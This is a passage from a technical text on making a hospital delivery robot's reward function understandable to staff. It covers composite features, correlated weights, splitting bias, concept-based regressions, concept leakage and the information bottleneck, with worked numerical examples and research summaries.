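So far the weights have been known, because the hospital's designers wrote them. But when a robot learns its reward from demonstrations, correlated features may make the individual weights meaningless.

If closeness to people and speed near people had the same value in every demonstration, weights of −5 and −3 would give every demonstration the same score as −8 and 0, or −10 and +2. The robot could not choose between these pairs from such data, however much it had. The pair it learned would depend on details of the learning algorithm, such as where the search starts or whether it penalises large weights, which would lead to −4 and −4. Someone who read the weights −10 and +2 would conclude that the robot is rewarded for speeding past people. Only the sum, −8, reflects the demonstrations, and the composite feature would have that weight.

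Features are rarely perfectly correlated, but a correlation ρ of 0.9 is enough to make their separate weights hard to estimate. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the variance of the estimated difference between the two weights is (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) times the variance of their estimated sum. At ρ = 0.9, this ratio is 19. The learner may therefore estimate the pair's combined weight well but estimate very poorly how that weight divides between the two features.

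In decision analysis, Marttunen and colleagues point out that how weight is divided between two objectives affects the outcome much less when the objectives are positively correlated than when they are negatively correlated. The wastewater case supports this indirectly. Among the pairs with fairly strong correlations (above 0.4), 59 were positive and 20 negative. When the researchers removed six of the objectives and rescaled the remaining weights, the top option changed for only one of the ten stakeholders. This is encouraging for merging objectives, which is less drastic than dropping them, although the researchers had picked the six partly because the ranking was not very sensitive to them.

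In the speed and noise example, a designer's reading of the weights should also depend on whether they were learned. If an engineer wrote +5 and −3, the trade-off is real and the explanation has to show it. But if a robot learned those weights from trips on which speed and noise rose together, the opposite signs may be an artifact of estimation. Before deciding whether to combine the features, the designers need some demonstrations in which speed and noise don't rise together, such as slow trips on a noisy floor. A composite accurately describes what such a robot has learned from its data, but the separate weights it hides will matter if the features stop moving together once the robot is in use.

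### Letting software choose the groups

A few people can agree on how to group eight features in an afternoon, but with eighty they will want help from an automatic method. Four such methods are worth comparing, and each preserves something different.

| Method | What it preserves | Can people name the composites? |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering by correlation | Which features move together | Usually, if the members also belong together in people's minds |
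| Principal component analysis | As much of the variation in the features as possible | Rarely, since each component mixes all the features |
| Factor analysis | The correlations between features | Sometimes, when each feature belongs mainly to one factor |
| Reward dimension reduction (Park and Sung) | The guarantee that the chosen policy is not wasteful | Not studied, and each composite mixes all the rewards |

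Clustering starts with every feature in its own group and repeatedly joins the two most similar groups until no remaining pair is similar enough. Each feature ends up in exactly one group, so a person can inspect each group's members. The method does not use the features' weights in the reward function. The designers can partly fix this by multiplying each feature by its weight before clustering, which aligns the signs automatically and keeps speed separate from motor noise.

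Principal component analysis (PCA) builds new variables that are uncorrelated with one another. The first is the weighted sum of the original features that captures the most variation in the data, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. For two standardised features with a positive correlation, the first component is proportional to their average. For speed and motor noise, this component captures 95% of the variation in the two features but explains only 54% of the variation in the reward. PCA preserves variation in what the robot measures, and the reward may not depend on most of that variation.

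The components are also hard to interpret. With eight features, each component is a sum of eight terms, some of which are usually negative. Marttunen and colleagues used PCA plots to see clusters and conflicts quickly, but they regard PCA as a tool for analysts, who in most cases should not present it directly to stakeholders.

Factor analysis assumes that each feature is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus some variation of its own. An analyst can then rotate the solution, which means re-expressing the same fit with different factors, so that each feature depends mainly on one factor. A factor that affects tray tilt and jerk but little else would be easy to name, perhaps as "rough handling". However, many rotations fit the data equally well, so the names depend partly on which one the analyst chooses. The factors also leave out the variation unique to each feature. If the reward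 function gives tray tilt a heavy weight because of spills unrelated to jerk, the "rough handling" factor will not account for those spills.

### Reducing rewards while the robot learns

Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, compress the rewards themselves into a few composites during training. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent receives several separate rewards and learns good behaviour for every possible weighting of them, so that a user can choose the weights later. They do this because the number of weightings to cover grows very quickly beyond the two to four rewards in most test problems.

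The method makes each composite a weighted average of all the original rewards, using positive weights that sum to one. A neural network then estimates the original rewards from the composites, and the method adjusts the averaging weights to make these estimates as accurate as possible. This favours composites that keep the information in the original rewards.

The weights are positive to ensure that any policy the agent learns from the composites is *Pareto-optimal* on the original rewards, meaning that no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another. Suppose a policy is the best for some weighting of the composites, but a second policy beats it on one original reward and matches it on all the rest. Every composite gives every original reward a positive weight, so the second policy would score higher on every composite, and the first could not have been the best.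 If any weight were negative, this argument would fail because improving on a reward could lower a composite.

The main experiment simulated a road junction with sixteen rewards, one for the waiting time in each inbound lane. The method reduced these to four. Park and Sung measured the hypervolume, which is the volume of outcomes that the learned policies match or beat, counted from a fixed poor result. Training on the four rewards gave a hypervolume 38 times as large as training the same algorithm on all sixteen. The hypervolume was zero with PCA, and also with the new method when the researchers no longer required the weights to be positive. In a simulated moon landing, where the method reduced five rewards to three, the hypervolume was 8 times as large.

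The 38-fold increase in volume exaggerates the improvement, because with sixteen dimensions, improving each by about 25% would produce it. With a more lenient reference point, the advantage shrank to 1.8-fold. PCA's failure matters more to anyone who wants to shorten a reward, since most engineers would try PCA first. A version of PCA limited to non-negative weights did better at the junction, but in its best runs all four composites were identical.

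The composites are hard to use as explanations because each one mixes all sixteen lanes, so what it measures can't be described briefly. The junction has four roads with four inbound lanes each, which suggests using one composite per road. Any driver would understand that grouping, but Park and Sung did not test it. It would preserve their guarantee of Pareto-optimality, provided that the designers have aligned the signs first. If every reward belongs to one group and has a positive weight within it, and every group has a positive weight in the total, a policy that was better on one reward and no worse on the others would still have a higher total.

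The guarantee is also too weak for an explanation. It ensures only that the policy is a reasonable compromise between the original rewards, but the hospital robot makes one particular compromise, fixed by its eight weights, and four composites learned this way might not be able to represent it. Park and Sung leave translating a user's weights into the shorter form to future work. Exact composites avoid this problem because the designers build them from the robot's weights.

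### Naming a composite and showing its weight

The last step is to name the composite and print its weight, and the evidence on this step is more about how people judge weights than about statistics. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives spelled out in three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more total weight to the parts of the list with more detail. This *splitting bias* appeared with several weighting techniques and was somewhat smaller with those that worked from overall judgements. Weber and colleagues suggest that more detailed attributes are more salient and come to mind more easily.

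The finding has held up fairly well. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviews five experiments on the bias. All five found differences between the split and unsplit weights, in some cases even though participants were told to avoid them. One of the five, *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008), involved local residents and students in a study of the regulation of a real lake and river system. The review also covers 61 published environmental and energy decisions, and its results suggest that weights in practice are sensitive to how many sub-objectives each branch of the list contains.

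Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, objects that the early experiments drew conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups. In one data set, people gave an objective an average weight of about 0.5 when they judged it whole and 0.64 when they judged its four parts. But one of them gave it 0.77 whole and 0.79 in parts, which is almost no bias. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, add that averaging tends to make weights more equal, whatever the individuals think. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen report a later experiment in which dividing an attribute could lower its weight as well as raise it. They suspect that people mostly use the numbers to express a ranking. So the way a list is divided changes people's weights, but a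 designer cannot predict the direction for any one reader.

The people in these experiments were all stating their own priorities, and none of the experiments tested how people read a robot's weights. The bias applies most directly when the hospital asks staff to correct the robot's weights or say what they should be. It could also affect a hurried reader who reads the headings and skips the numbers.

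Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, offer a simple model of how this might work, in which people start by giving every item on the list an equal share and then adjust towards what they really think. Under this model, merging only some of the hospital robot's features can mislead readers. The two features about people take up two of the eight rows in the full table, so a reader's starting point for them is 25%, although they hold 8 of the 19 units of weight, or 42%. If a designer merges just those two, they take up one row of seven and the starting point falls to 14%, which makes safety look less important. Merging all eight features into four pairs keeps the starting point at 25%, which is still too low.

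The designers can also print the shares so that no one has to guess them. They need to use one formula consistently, because the same reward would have a printed weight of about 4 instead of 8 if "risk to people" were the sum of its members instead of their average. Even with a consistent formula, a summed weight describes the effect of all the members rising together. If route length and stops tend to move in opposite directions, "delay" will usually matter less than its weight of 3 suggests.

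A composite feature's name needs as much care as its number. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert cite evidence that an abstract label may not mean the same to people as the list of concrete things it stands for. "Risk to people" might suggest collisions to one nurse and infection to another, though the robot measures neither. Listing the composite's members beside its name limits the misunderstanding and shows the 5 and the 3 that the composite hid.

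| Heading | Weight | Share of total (rounded) | Made up of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to people | −8 | 42% | Closeness to people (5), speed near people (3) |
| Rough handling | −6 | 32% | Tray tilt (4), jerk (2) |
| Delay | −3 | 16% | Route length (2), stops (1) |
| Wear | −2 | 11% | Battery use (1), door contacts (1) |

An operator who has only a minute can read just the first three columns, and a technician who wants the original eight weights can find them in the fourth.

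## Rewriting the reward in concepts people already use

Listing a composite's members beside its name helps only readers who know what those members are. In many robots the raw features are pixels, joint angles or activations (the outputs of a neural network's internal units). Suppose the hospital replaces its robot's eight handwritten features with a network that scores camera images. Feature 212 may have a large weight, but a nurse will not recognise what the average of features 212 and 87 represents.

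The designers can instead start from concepts that staff already use, such as "near a person" or "carrying liquid", and fit a weight to each by regression, as Sanneman and Shah propose. The robot keeps its original reward, and the concepts serve only to explain it.

### Fitting weights to concepts

The work has five steps.

1. Ask the people who will read the explanation which properties of a situation they think matter to the robot, and keep their wording.
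2. For each concept, gather examples of states where it holds and states where it does not, and train a detector that returns 1 or 0.
3. Run the detectors on a sample of logged states and fit a linear regression of the robot's own reward on their outputs.
4. Test the result on states left out of the regression.
5. Look at the states with the largest errors, ask people what those states have in common, add that as a concept and fit again.

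The regression produces a short reward of the form b + v₁c₁(s) + v₂c₂(s) + …, where each c is a detector's output, each v is that concept's weight, and the intercept b is the predicted reward when no concept holds.

Suppose the staff supply the two concepts above, and the robot meets all four combinations equally often. Its network gives the rewards in the second column.

| State | Robot's reward | Fit with two concepts | Error |
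|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Near a person | −4 | −5 | −1 |
| Carrying liquid | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Both | −9 | −8 | +1 |

The best weights are −6 for "near a person" and −3 for "carrying liquid", with an intercept of 1. Being near a person lowers the reward by 4 when the robot isn't carrying liquid and by 8 when it is, and the weight of −6 is the average of these two effects. The fit is off by 1 in every state, so the mean squared error is 1. The variance of the reward is 12.25, so the two concepts explain 1 − 1/12.25, or 92%, of it.

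A two-concept fit of 92% can still mislead a reader about the robot's behaviour, even though it puts the four states in the right order. A robot carrying soup loses 9 for passing a visitor once and 1 for each stretch of empty corridor, so it will accept a detour of up to eight empty stretches to avoid the visitor. The fit puts these losses at 8 and 2, so a reader would expect the robot to accept a detour of no more than three.

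Adding the concept "carrying liquid near a person" makes the fit exact. The weights become −4 for "near a person", −1 for "carrying liquid" and −4 for the combination, with an intercept of 0, so the total is −9 when both concepts hold. Most people would understand the added concept immediately because they know hot soup can burn someone. Ten concepts would have 45 possible pairs, though, so designers should add only the combinations that correct errors in the fit.

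The fit also depends on which states are in the sample. If the robot had never carried liquid past anyone, the regression would return weights of −4 and −1 and match every logged state. It would predict −5 for carrying liquid past someone, when the robot's actual reward is −9. Ordinary logs can easily lack the combinations that matter most for safety, so the designers may have to create them in simulation.

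Faulty detectors distort the weights too. If the detector for "near a person" gives the wrong answer at random in 10% of states, its weight in the two-concept fit shrinks from −6 to −4.8, and readers will underestimate how much being near a person affects the robot's choices. The designers should check each detector against human-labelled states before printing the weights.

### Collecting the vocabulary

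In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) collected concepts from people who had tried the task. The task was Sokoban, a computer puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one version, each push carried a penalty of 10 instead of 1 until the player turned on a switch. In the other, the penalty was 10 for pushes made from certain pink cells. Afterwards, the players described what they thought was relevant to particular actions. Six players of the switch version produced 25 distinct concepts, and seven players of the other version produced 38, such as whether the cell above was empty.

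The researchers kept 18 and 32 of these, chosen by how often they occurred in the game, and wrote scripts to generate examples of each. The resulting detectors were more than 99% accurate on average. Detectors for a hospital camera would probably do worse, because Sokoban has only a few kinds of object on a plain grid. Choosing concepts by frequency is also risky for a robot, because "child sitting on the floor" may be rare in the logs but still belong in the explanation.

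Many useful concepts describe a relation between objects. "Near a person", for example, depends on the positions of both the robot and the person. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents agents that use such relations to play nine Atari games. Each agent computes relations such as distance and speed from the objects on the screen and their properties, using functions that a person can read. It chooses its actions based on these relations, and an expert can also write an extra reward as a weighted sum of them.

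Delfosse and colleagues used readable relations to find a fault in agents trained on Pong, a simple game of table tennis. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball, so an agent can place its own paddle by tracking the opponent's. When they hid the opponent, a conventional agent could not even catch the ball. They could fix this in the concept-based agent by removing the opponent's paddle from the distance relation. Concepts that nearly always hold together cause the same trouble in a regression as correlated raw features.

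### Answering one question with a few concepts

A regression describes the reward as a whole, whereas a method by Sreedharan and colleagues explains why the agent did not follow a different plan proposed by the user. If the user's plan would fail, the software finds the first step that fails and identifies a condition missing at that step. If the plan would work but at a higher cost, the software looks for concepts that account for the difference.

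The method describes costs with an *abstract cost function*, which gives the lowest cost of an action in any state where a given set of concepts all hold. It supports statements of the form "this action costs at least k when these concepts hold". When the hospital robot's rewards are converted to costs, continuing to drive costs at least 4 near a person, at least 1 when carrying liquid, and at least 9 when both are true. Unlike the averages from a regression, these lower bounds never exceed the true cost, provided the software has encountered the lowest-cost cases.

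Suppose the robot took a route with a penalty of 7, and a nurse asks why it did not carry the soup straight past a visitor. The software then searches for an explanation.

1. It simulates the nurse's plan and lists the concepts that hold at each step.
2. Allowing one concept per step, it picks the concept with the highest guaranteed cost. Here this is "near a person", at 4.
3. It adds up the guaranteed costs over the steps and compares the total with the cost of the robot's own plan. As 4 is less than 7, one concept is not enough.
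4. It allows two concepts per step. The pair guarantees a cost of 9, which is more than 7, so the search stops.

The nurse learns that passing a person while carrying liquid has a penalty of at least 9, and that the robot's route had a penalty of 7. If the route's penalty had been only 3, "near a person" would have been a sufficient answer. The search is meant to find the smallest set of concepts that answers the question, but it handles each step of the plan separately, so it may not always find that set.

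The search can also end without an answer. If the staff had never mentioned liquid, the software would try every concept in its vocabulary, reach a guaranteed cost of only 4, still below 7, and report that the list of concepts is incomplete. This warning is useful because a regression returns weights even when a concept is missing. Someone then has to supply the missing concept, and Sreedharan and colleagues suggest helping them by highlighting the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's decision.

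Because the software estimates each lower bound from a sample of states near the two plans, it also calculates how likely the bound is to be true. Let p be the current probability that an action costs at least k when a concept holds, and let q be the share of all runs of that action that cost at least k. If the software samples another state where the concept holds and the cost is indeed at least k, the probability rises to

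p / (p + q(1 − p))

If p starts at 0.5 and q is 0.25, one such observation raises p to 0.80, a second to 0.94 and a third to 0.98. If q is large, each observation raises p only slightly, because the cost would probably have been high anyway. The full calculation also allows for detector errors. The designers set a confidence threshold, and the software withholds any explanation below it.

The confidence threshold is hard to choose. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the software identified the right missing condition in all four test cases, but its confidence in one was only 0.51 because the condition held in so many states that observing it was weak evidence. A threshold of 0.9 would have suppressed that correct answer. For the costs in Sokoban, average confidence was above 0.99.

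Sreedharan and colleagues tested the explanations on 100 students. In the first study, 20 people compared an explanation that named the missing condition with a plain statement of which action had failed, and 19 preferred the missing condition. Another 20 compared the concept-based account of costs with a list of what each action cost. Of these, 16 preferred the concepts according to the paper's main text, but 14 according to its appendix. The discrepancy matters because, if people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would still occur about one time in nine. People rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at about 3.5 out of 5 for missing conditions and 3.2 for costs.

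In the second study, people played a version of Sokoban in which pushing the box before turning on the switch ended the attempt. After each such failure, one group read which condition was missing, and the other saw a saliency map of the screen. The 23 people who read the condition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw the map (p = 0.021). They also took fewer steps, 36 versus 53 (p = 0.038).

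These results support using familiar words, but the large difference in speed came from explaining a rule of the game. Explanations of cost are closer to explanations of a reward, and only the preference result supports them.

### Concepts as lists of readable features

If a concept's detector is a neural network, the explanation depends on another model that people cannot inspect. Lage and Doshi-Velez avoid this by defining each concept as a list of raw features. A concept applies when at least one feature on its list is present, so anyone can check what it means. The user starts each list with a single feature, and the software then suggests additions.

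To choose a suggestion, the software estimates how much adding each unused feature to the list would improve its predictions, and keeps the top 5%. From these it picks the one the user is most likely to accept, based on its similarity to features the user has already accepted or rejected. The software adds the feature only if the user accepts it, and refits the weights after each change to the list.

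Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this on two datasets. The first task was to predict from the words in reviews whether a restaurant had a good or bad average rating. The second was to predict from medical codes whether a patient would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. The table compares the method with two other ways of learning concepts interactively and with a random forest, a strong predictor that uses no concepts. Concept accuracy measures how often the learned concept agreed with the researchers' own definition.

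| Method | Restaurants: concepts | Restaurants: predictions | Patients: concepts | Patients: predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting features | 71% | 78% | 78% | 61% |
| Labelling whole examples | 61% | 75% | 60% | 58% |
| Guided topic model | 60% | 81% | 65% | 61% |
| Random forest | – | 94% | – | 67% |

After only ten suggestions per concept, the method learned concepts closer to the intended ones. For the patients, a list of relevant features picked at random needed about 50 per concept to predict as well. But the method lost accuracy, especially for the restaurants, where the random forest did far better.

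In this comparison, a program stood in for users. It accepted every feature on a handwritten list and rejected the rest, whereas real people would hesitate and change their minds. The comparison also tested prediction rather than explanation of a reward. A designer could replace the label with the robot's reward and use linear regression, but that would need its own test.

This approach suits robots that log events under technical codes. A nurse or technician could agree that "bumper pressed" and "door sensor retry" both belong under "trouble with a door". It is no use for camera images, because nobody can say whether a pixel belongs under "near a person".

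### Planning with named quantities from the start

Designers who are free to change the robot's planner can avoid the regression. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) defines the planner's cost as a weighted sum of *quality attributes*, quantities that users already care about. In its example of a simulated robot that delivers packages in a building, the attributes are travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Because these concepts are part of the robot's objective, the explanation needs no separate approximation.

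Travel time and collisions are easier to put into words than intrusiveness, because time has a standard unit and the robot can count collisions. The designers can give intrusiveness a penalty score for planning, but a score of 7 would mean nothing to a user. The software instead reports that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

The explanation also describes the tradeoffs the robot made. For each attribute, the software looks for another plan that improves that attribute by a worthwhile amount while worsening the others as little as possible. It then tells the user what the other plan would gain and lose, and that the robot rejected it because the loss outweighed the gain. For example, the robot may have rejected a route five minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. If no plan can improve an attribute, the software reports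 that its value is already the best possible. The designers have to choose how large an improvement to require, since comparing two nearly identical plans would teach the user very little.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested this with 99 people recruited online. Each person received a set of priorities in dollars, such as a dollar per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available under those priorities. They did this for three plans. Everyone saw each plan on a map, along with its values for the three attributes, and 50 of the 99 also saw the comparisons with other plans. With the comparisons, the odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1), and people's confidence was 0.42 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4.

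For a typical person and question, the study's regression implies that comparisons raised the chance of a correct answer from about 68% to 89% when the robot's priorities matched the person's, and from about 44% to 75% when they differed. Without comparisons, people did slightly worse than guessing at noticing that the robot's priorities differed from their own, and they were no less confident in those answers.

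Both groups saw the attributes, so the study does not measure the benefit of familiar concepts over technical features. It does suggest that even three well-named quantities are not enough for judging a trade-off, and that people also need to see how the alternatives would have scored on them. The hospital could add such a comparison to its short table of weights.

### Language models as a source of concepts

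Interviewing staff and labelling examples takes time, and several recent systems use a language model for part of the work. In the robot studies, the model proposes or selects the features that the robot itself uses. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, from October 2026, gives the fullest account. After a person corrects the robot, a language model (GPT-4o) adds, widens and removes features in three separate steps. It adds a feature only if the current ones cannot account for the correction, and it writes the code that computes the new feature.

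Dividing the work this way helped. In seven simulated navigation tasks, where 1 is the best possible reward and 0 the worst, the method scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Asking the same language model for a complete new feature list in one go scored between 0.64 and 0.99, with the lowest score on the simplest task, which only required adding a feature. In a simulation of a robot arm that received five corrections in a row, the method kept its high score, while the alternatives got worse as irrelevant features built up.

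Twelve people then typed corrections to teach the simulated arm preferences chosen by the researchers, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They rated the method as better at understanding what they meant than one that could only add features (p = 0.006) and one that could only remove them (p = 0.031). The researchers acknowledge that the language model relies on common sense and breaks down on personal or unusual preferences. It also ignores any part of a correction that concerns weights, so "stay even further from the laptop" does not increase the laptop's weight.

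To rule out irrelevant features, Merker and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which ones a typical human would consider necessary for doing the task safely and well. This works for tasks involving coffee and laptops, but a typical human may not know that the corridor outside a particular ward has to stay clear for emergency beds. A language model can draft the hospital's vocabulary of features, but the staff should still edit it.

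A language model can also write the whole reward as a program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) starts from recordings of expert behaviour and uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. It recovered accurate rewards in tests on simulated bodies, grid-world instructions and Android phone tasks. An engineer can read and check such a program, which is a clear improvement on a list of activations, but a nurse would still need someone to turn it into a few familiar concepts.

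Concept bottleneck reward models go further and build the concepts into the reward while it is being learned. They are named after *concept bottleneck models*, neural networks that first predict named concepts and then base their final answer on those. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models rather than robots. Its reward scores written answers to prompts using a weighted sum of ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. GPT-4o supplied the training labels by judging which of two answers was better on each concept.

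A second network sets the weights according to the prompt, so correctness can count for more in one request than in another. Varying weights would also solve the problem with the soup. "Near a person" could have a weight of −4 when the tray holds no liquid and −8 when it does, so the explanation wouldn't need a third concept. But the reader would have to follow two sets of weights, and separate lines for the three concepts are probably easier to read.

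Laguna and colleagues' main contribution is a method for training with fewer labels. After each round of training, the software selects the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. The model's concept scores became accurate faster than with randomly chosen labels, and it predicted which answer people would prefer about as well. A simpler rule, choosing the concepts with the most uncertain scores, gave no clear benefit. A robot team could try Laguna and colleagues' method when asking staff to label camera images, though a result on written answers may not carry over.

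### Concept leakage

The regression on the hospital robot's concepts used detectors that output 1 or 0. Most neural networks produce a score in between, and designers may want to keep that score because it often carries more information. But some of that information may be unrelated to the named concept, a problem researchers call *concept leakage*.

Suppose the staff have so far suggested only one concept, "near a person". The designers train a detector for it on images of people taken mostly at mealtimes, when the robot carries soup, so the detector's score depends partly on whether there is soup on the tray.

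| State | Truly near a person | Detector's score | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near a person | 1 | 0.8 | −4 |
| Carrying liquid | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1.0 | −9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector is right in every state, so checking its accuracy would not reveal a problem. Regressing the reward on the detector's 1-or-0 answers gives "near a person" a weight of −6 and explains 73% of the variance, while regressing it on the raw scores gives a weight of −7.9 and explains 88%. The improvement comes from the soup, which the second explanation leaves out. That explanation also overstates how much being near a person lowers the reward.

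*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information the scores provide about the final answer beyond what the 1-or-0 concepts provide. In the example, the leakage is one bit, because knowing only that the robot is near a person leaves two equally likely rewards, −4 and −9, and the score reveals which it is.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how easily leakage happens. They trained detectors for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. Both concepts were false for every image, so they should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. But a second network that received only the two detectors' scores was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector's score depends on how far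 an image lies from the concept's boundary, and this distance tends to differ between digits.

Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to predict whether at least two of three independent concepts were true. They gave it only two of the concepts and trained its detectors together with the final prediction. It scored 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while a network using the true values of those two concepts scored only 0.875. The detectors' outputs for the two named concepts also contained information about the third. As a result, the fitted model overstated the importance of one named concept, much as the soup inflated the weight of "near a person".

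Some natural remedies for leakage don't fully work. Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even when they trained the detectors before the final prediction, as in the digits example. Giving the network a spare slot for the missing concept did not help, because the slot did not consistently match that concept. Making the scores uncorrelated did not remove other kinds of dependence. Answers of 1 or 0 carry much less extra information than graded scores, but a large enough set of them can still reveal a good deal about the raw data. Laguna and colleagues' reward model uses graded scores and trains its concepts and preferences together, so it is worth checking for leakage.

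Leakage is hard to notice because it does not lower a model's performance. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that stored the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and used it to predict that a person was male. The paper proposes a leakage score that compares learned concepts with their true labels, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If the learned versions predict the answer better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) offers another measure, based on information theory, and warns that when a concept's score leaks, it cannot be read as the probability that the concept is present.

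The hospital's designers can run a simpler check in simulation by keeping the visitor in place and adding soup to the tray. If the score for "near a person" changes, the detector is responding to soup as well as people. They can then retrain it on images in which people and soup appear independently, and use its 1-or-0 outputs in the regression.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete and a model confined to such a list will make poor predictions. For instance, a model that has no concept of scales will struggle to recognise reptiles. On this view, leakage is benign provided that the model still responds correctly when a person overrides its concept scores with the true values. Training can encourage this by also penalising errors made after such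 corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that if the list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either.

This is a reasonable defence of leakage in a model that has to make the decisions itself. The hospital robot decides using its original reward, so its explanation doesn't need the extra accuracy that hidden information would give. With 1-or-0 answers, "near a person" leaves 27% of the variance unexplained because a concept is missing. The designers can see this and ask the staff for another concept, and "carrying liquid" accounts for most of the remaining variance.

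## Choosing how much detail to keep

Every concept the staff add brings the explanation closer to the robot's reward but gives the reader one more thing to keep in mind, so the designers need a way to decide when to stop. Sanneman and colleagues use the *information bottleneck*, a method from information theory that measures how much detail an abstraction keeps. Designers can then compare that detail with the accuracy it brings.

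### Measuring detail and error

The method uses three variables. X is the input, which for the hospital robot is a situation described by all its raw feature values. Y is the reward for that situation. Z is the abstraction, a label for the group the situation belongs to, such as "crowded corridor". A reader who knows only Z should be able to predict Y fairly well.

*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes the method as compressing X into categories that preserve as much information as possible about Y. Researchers have applied it to colour words, pronoun systems and tense markers, because speakers, like the designers, face a choice about how much detail to keep. "Crimson" identifies a colour more exactly than "red", but a language with both words makes more distinctions.

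Information comes in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The *mutual information* I(X;Z) is the average number of bits that Z reveals about X. The designers look for the abstraction that maximises

I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

I(Y;Z) is the abstraction's *informativeness*, the number of bits it keeps about the reward. I(X;Z) is its *complexity*, the number of bits it keeps about the original situation. The number β sets the price of complexity. When β is low, the best abstraction has many narrow groups, and as β rises the groups merge. Written out, complexity is

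I(X;Z) = Σₓ P(x) Σ_z P(z|x) log₂ [P(z|x) / P(z)]

where P(z|x) is the probability that situation x gets label z, and P(z) is how common that label is overall. If each situation always gets the same label, this simplifies to −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z). Two equally common groups then cost 1 bit, and eight cost 3 bits. Two groups that cover 90% and 10% of situations cost only 0.47 bits, although the reader still sees two entries.

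Because rewards are continuous numbers, Sanneman and colleagues judge an abstraction by its *distortion* instead of its informativeness. Over n situations, this is

D = (1/n) Σ (Ŷ(Z) − Y)²

where Ŷ(Z) is the best prediction of the reward from the label, which is the average reward of the group.

The bottleneck shortens an explanation differently from composite features. In a spreadsheet with a row for each situation and a column for each raw feature, composite features merge columns, whereas the bottleneck merges rows with similar rewards. A reader can then recognise the kind of situation and look up its reward without doing any sums. But she may not be able to tell from the group why the reward is low, since a near miss with a visitor and a tilted tray of soup could end up in the same group.

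### An example with four corridors

Suppose the robot meets four situations equally often. The reward for an empty corridor is 0.9 on the ground floor and 0.7 upstairs, and the reward for a crowded one is −0.7 on the ground floor and −0.9 upstairs.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 bits | 0.65 |
| Empty or crowded | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| Ground floor or upstairs | 1 bit | 0.64 |
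| Each on its own | 2 bits | 0 |

With a single group, the best prediction is the average, 0, and the mean squared error is 0.65. Grouping by crowding gives predictions of 0.8 and −0.8, each off by 0.1. Grouping by floor pairs 0.9 with −0.7 and 0.7 with −0.9, so the predictions are 0.1 and −0.1, each off by 0.8. The two groupings are equally complex, but grouping by floor barely improves on using a single group.

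The original objective gives these two groupings the same informativeness. All four rewards are different, so a label from either grouping narrows four possible rewards to two, which is 1 bit. Mutual information depends on how likely the rewards are, not on how far apart they are. Minimising distortion avoids this problem, and so does blurring the rewards so that nearby values become hard to tell apart. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* describes a similar step for colour words, in which each colour's meaning is a spread of neighbouring colours that people find hard to distinguish. If the blur makes 0.9 look the same as 0.7, and −0.7 the same as −0.9, then grouping by crowding gives 1 bit about the reward and grouping by floor gives none.

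The designers can now choose a weight for complexity, measured in bits, and pick the grouping that minimises distortion plus that weight times the complexity. In this example, "empty or crowded" is the best of the four groupings for any weight between 0.01 and 0.64. The choice will rarely be this clear for real rewards.

Distortion also assumes that the reader knows the average reward of each group. In the soup example, "near a person" and "carrying liquid" together distinguish all four states, so their distortion is 0. But the weighted sum of the two concepts was wrong by 1 in every state, and readers will make that error if the hospital prints weights instead of group averages.

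### Do the two numbers match what people experience?

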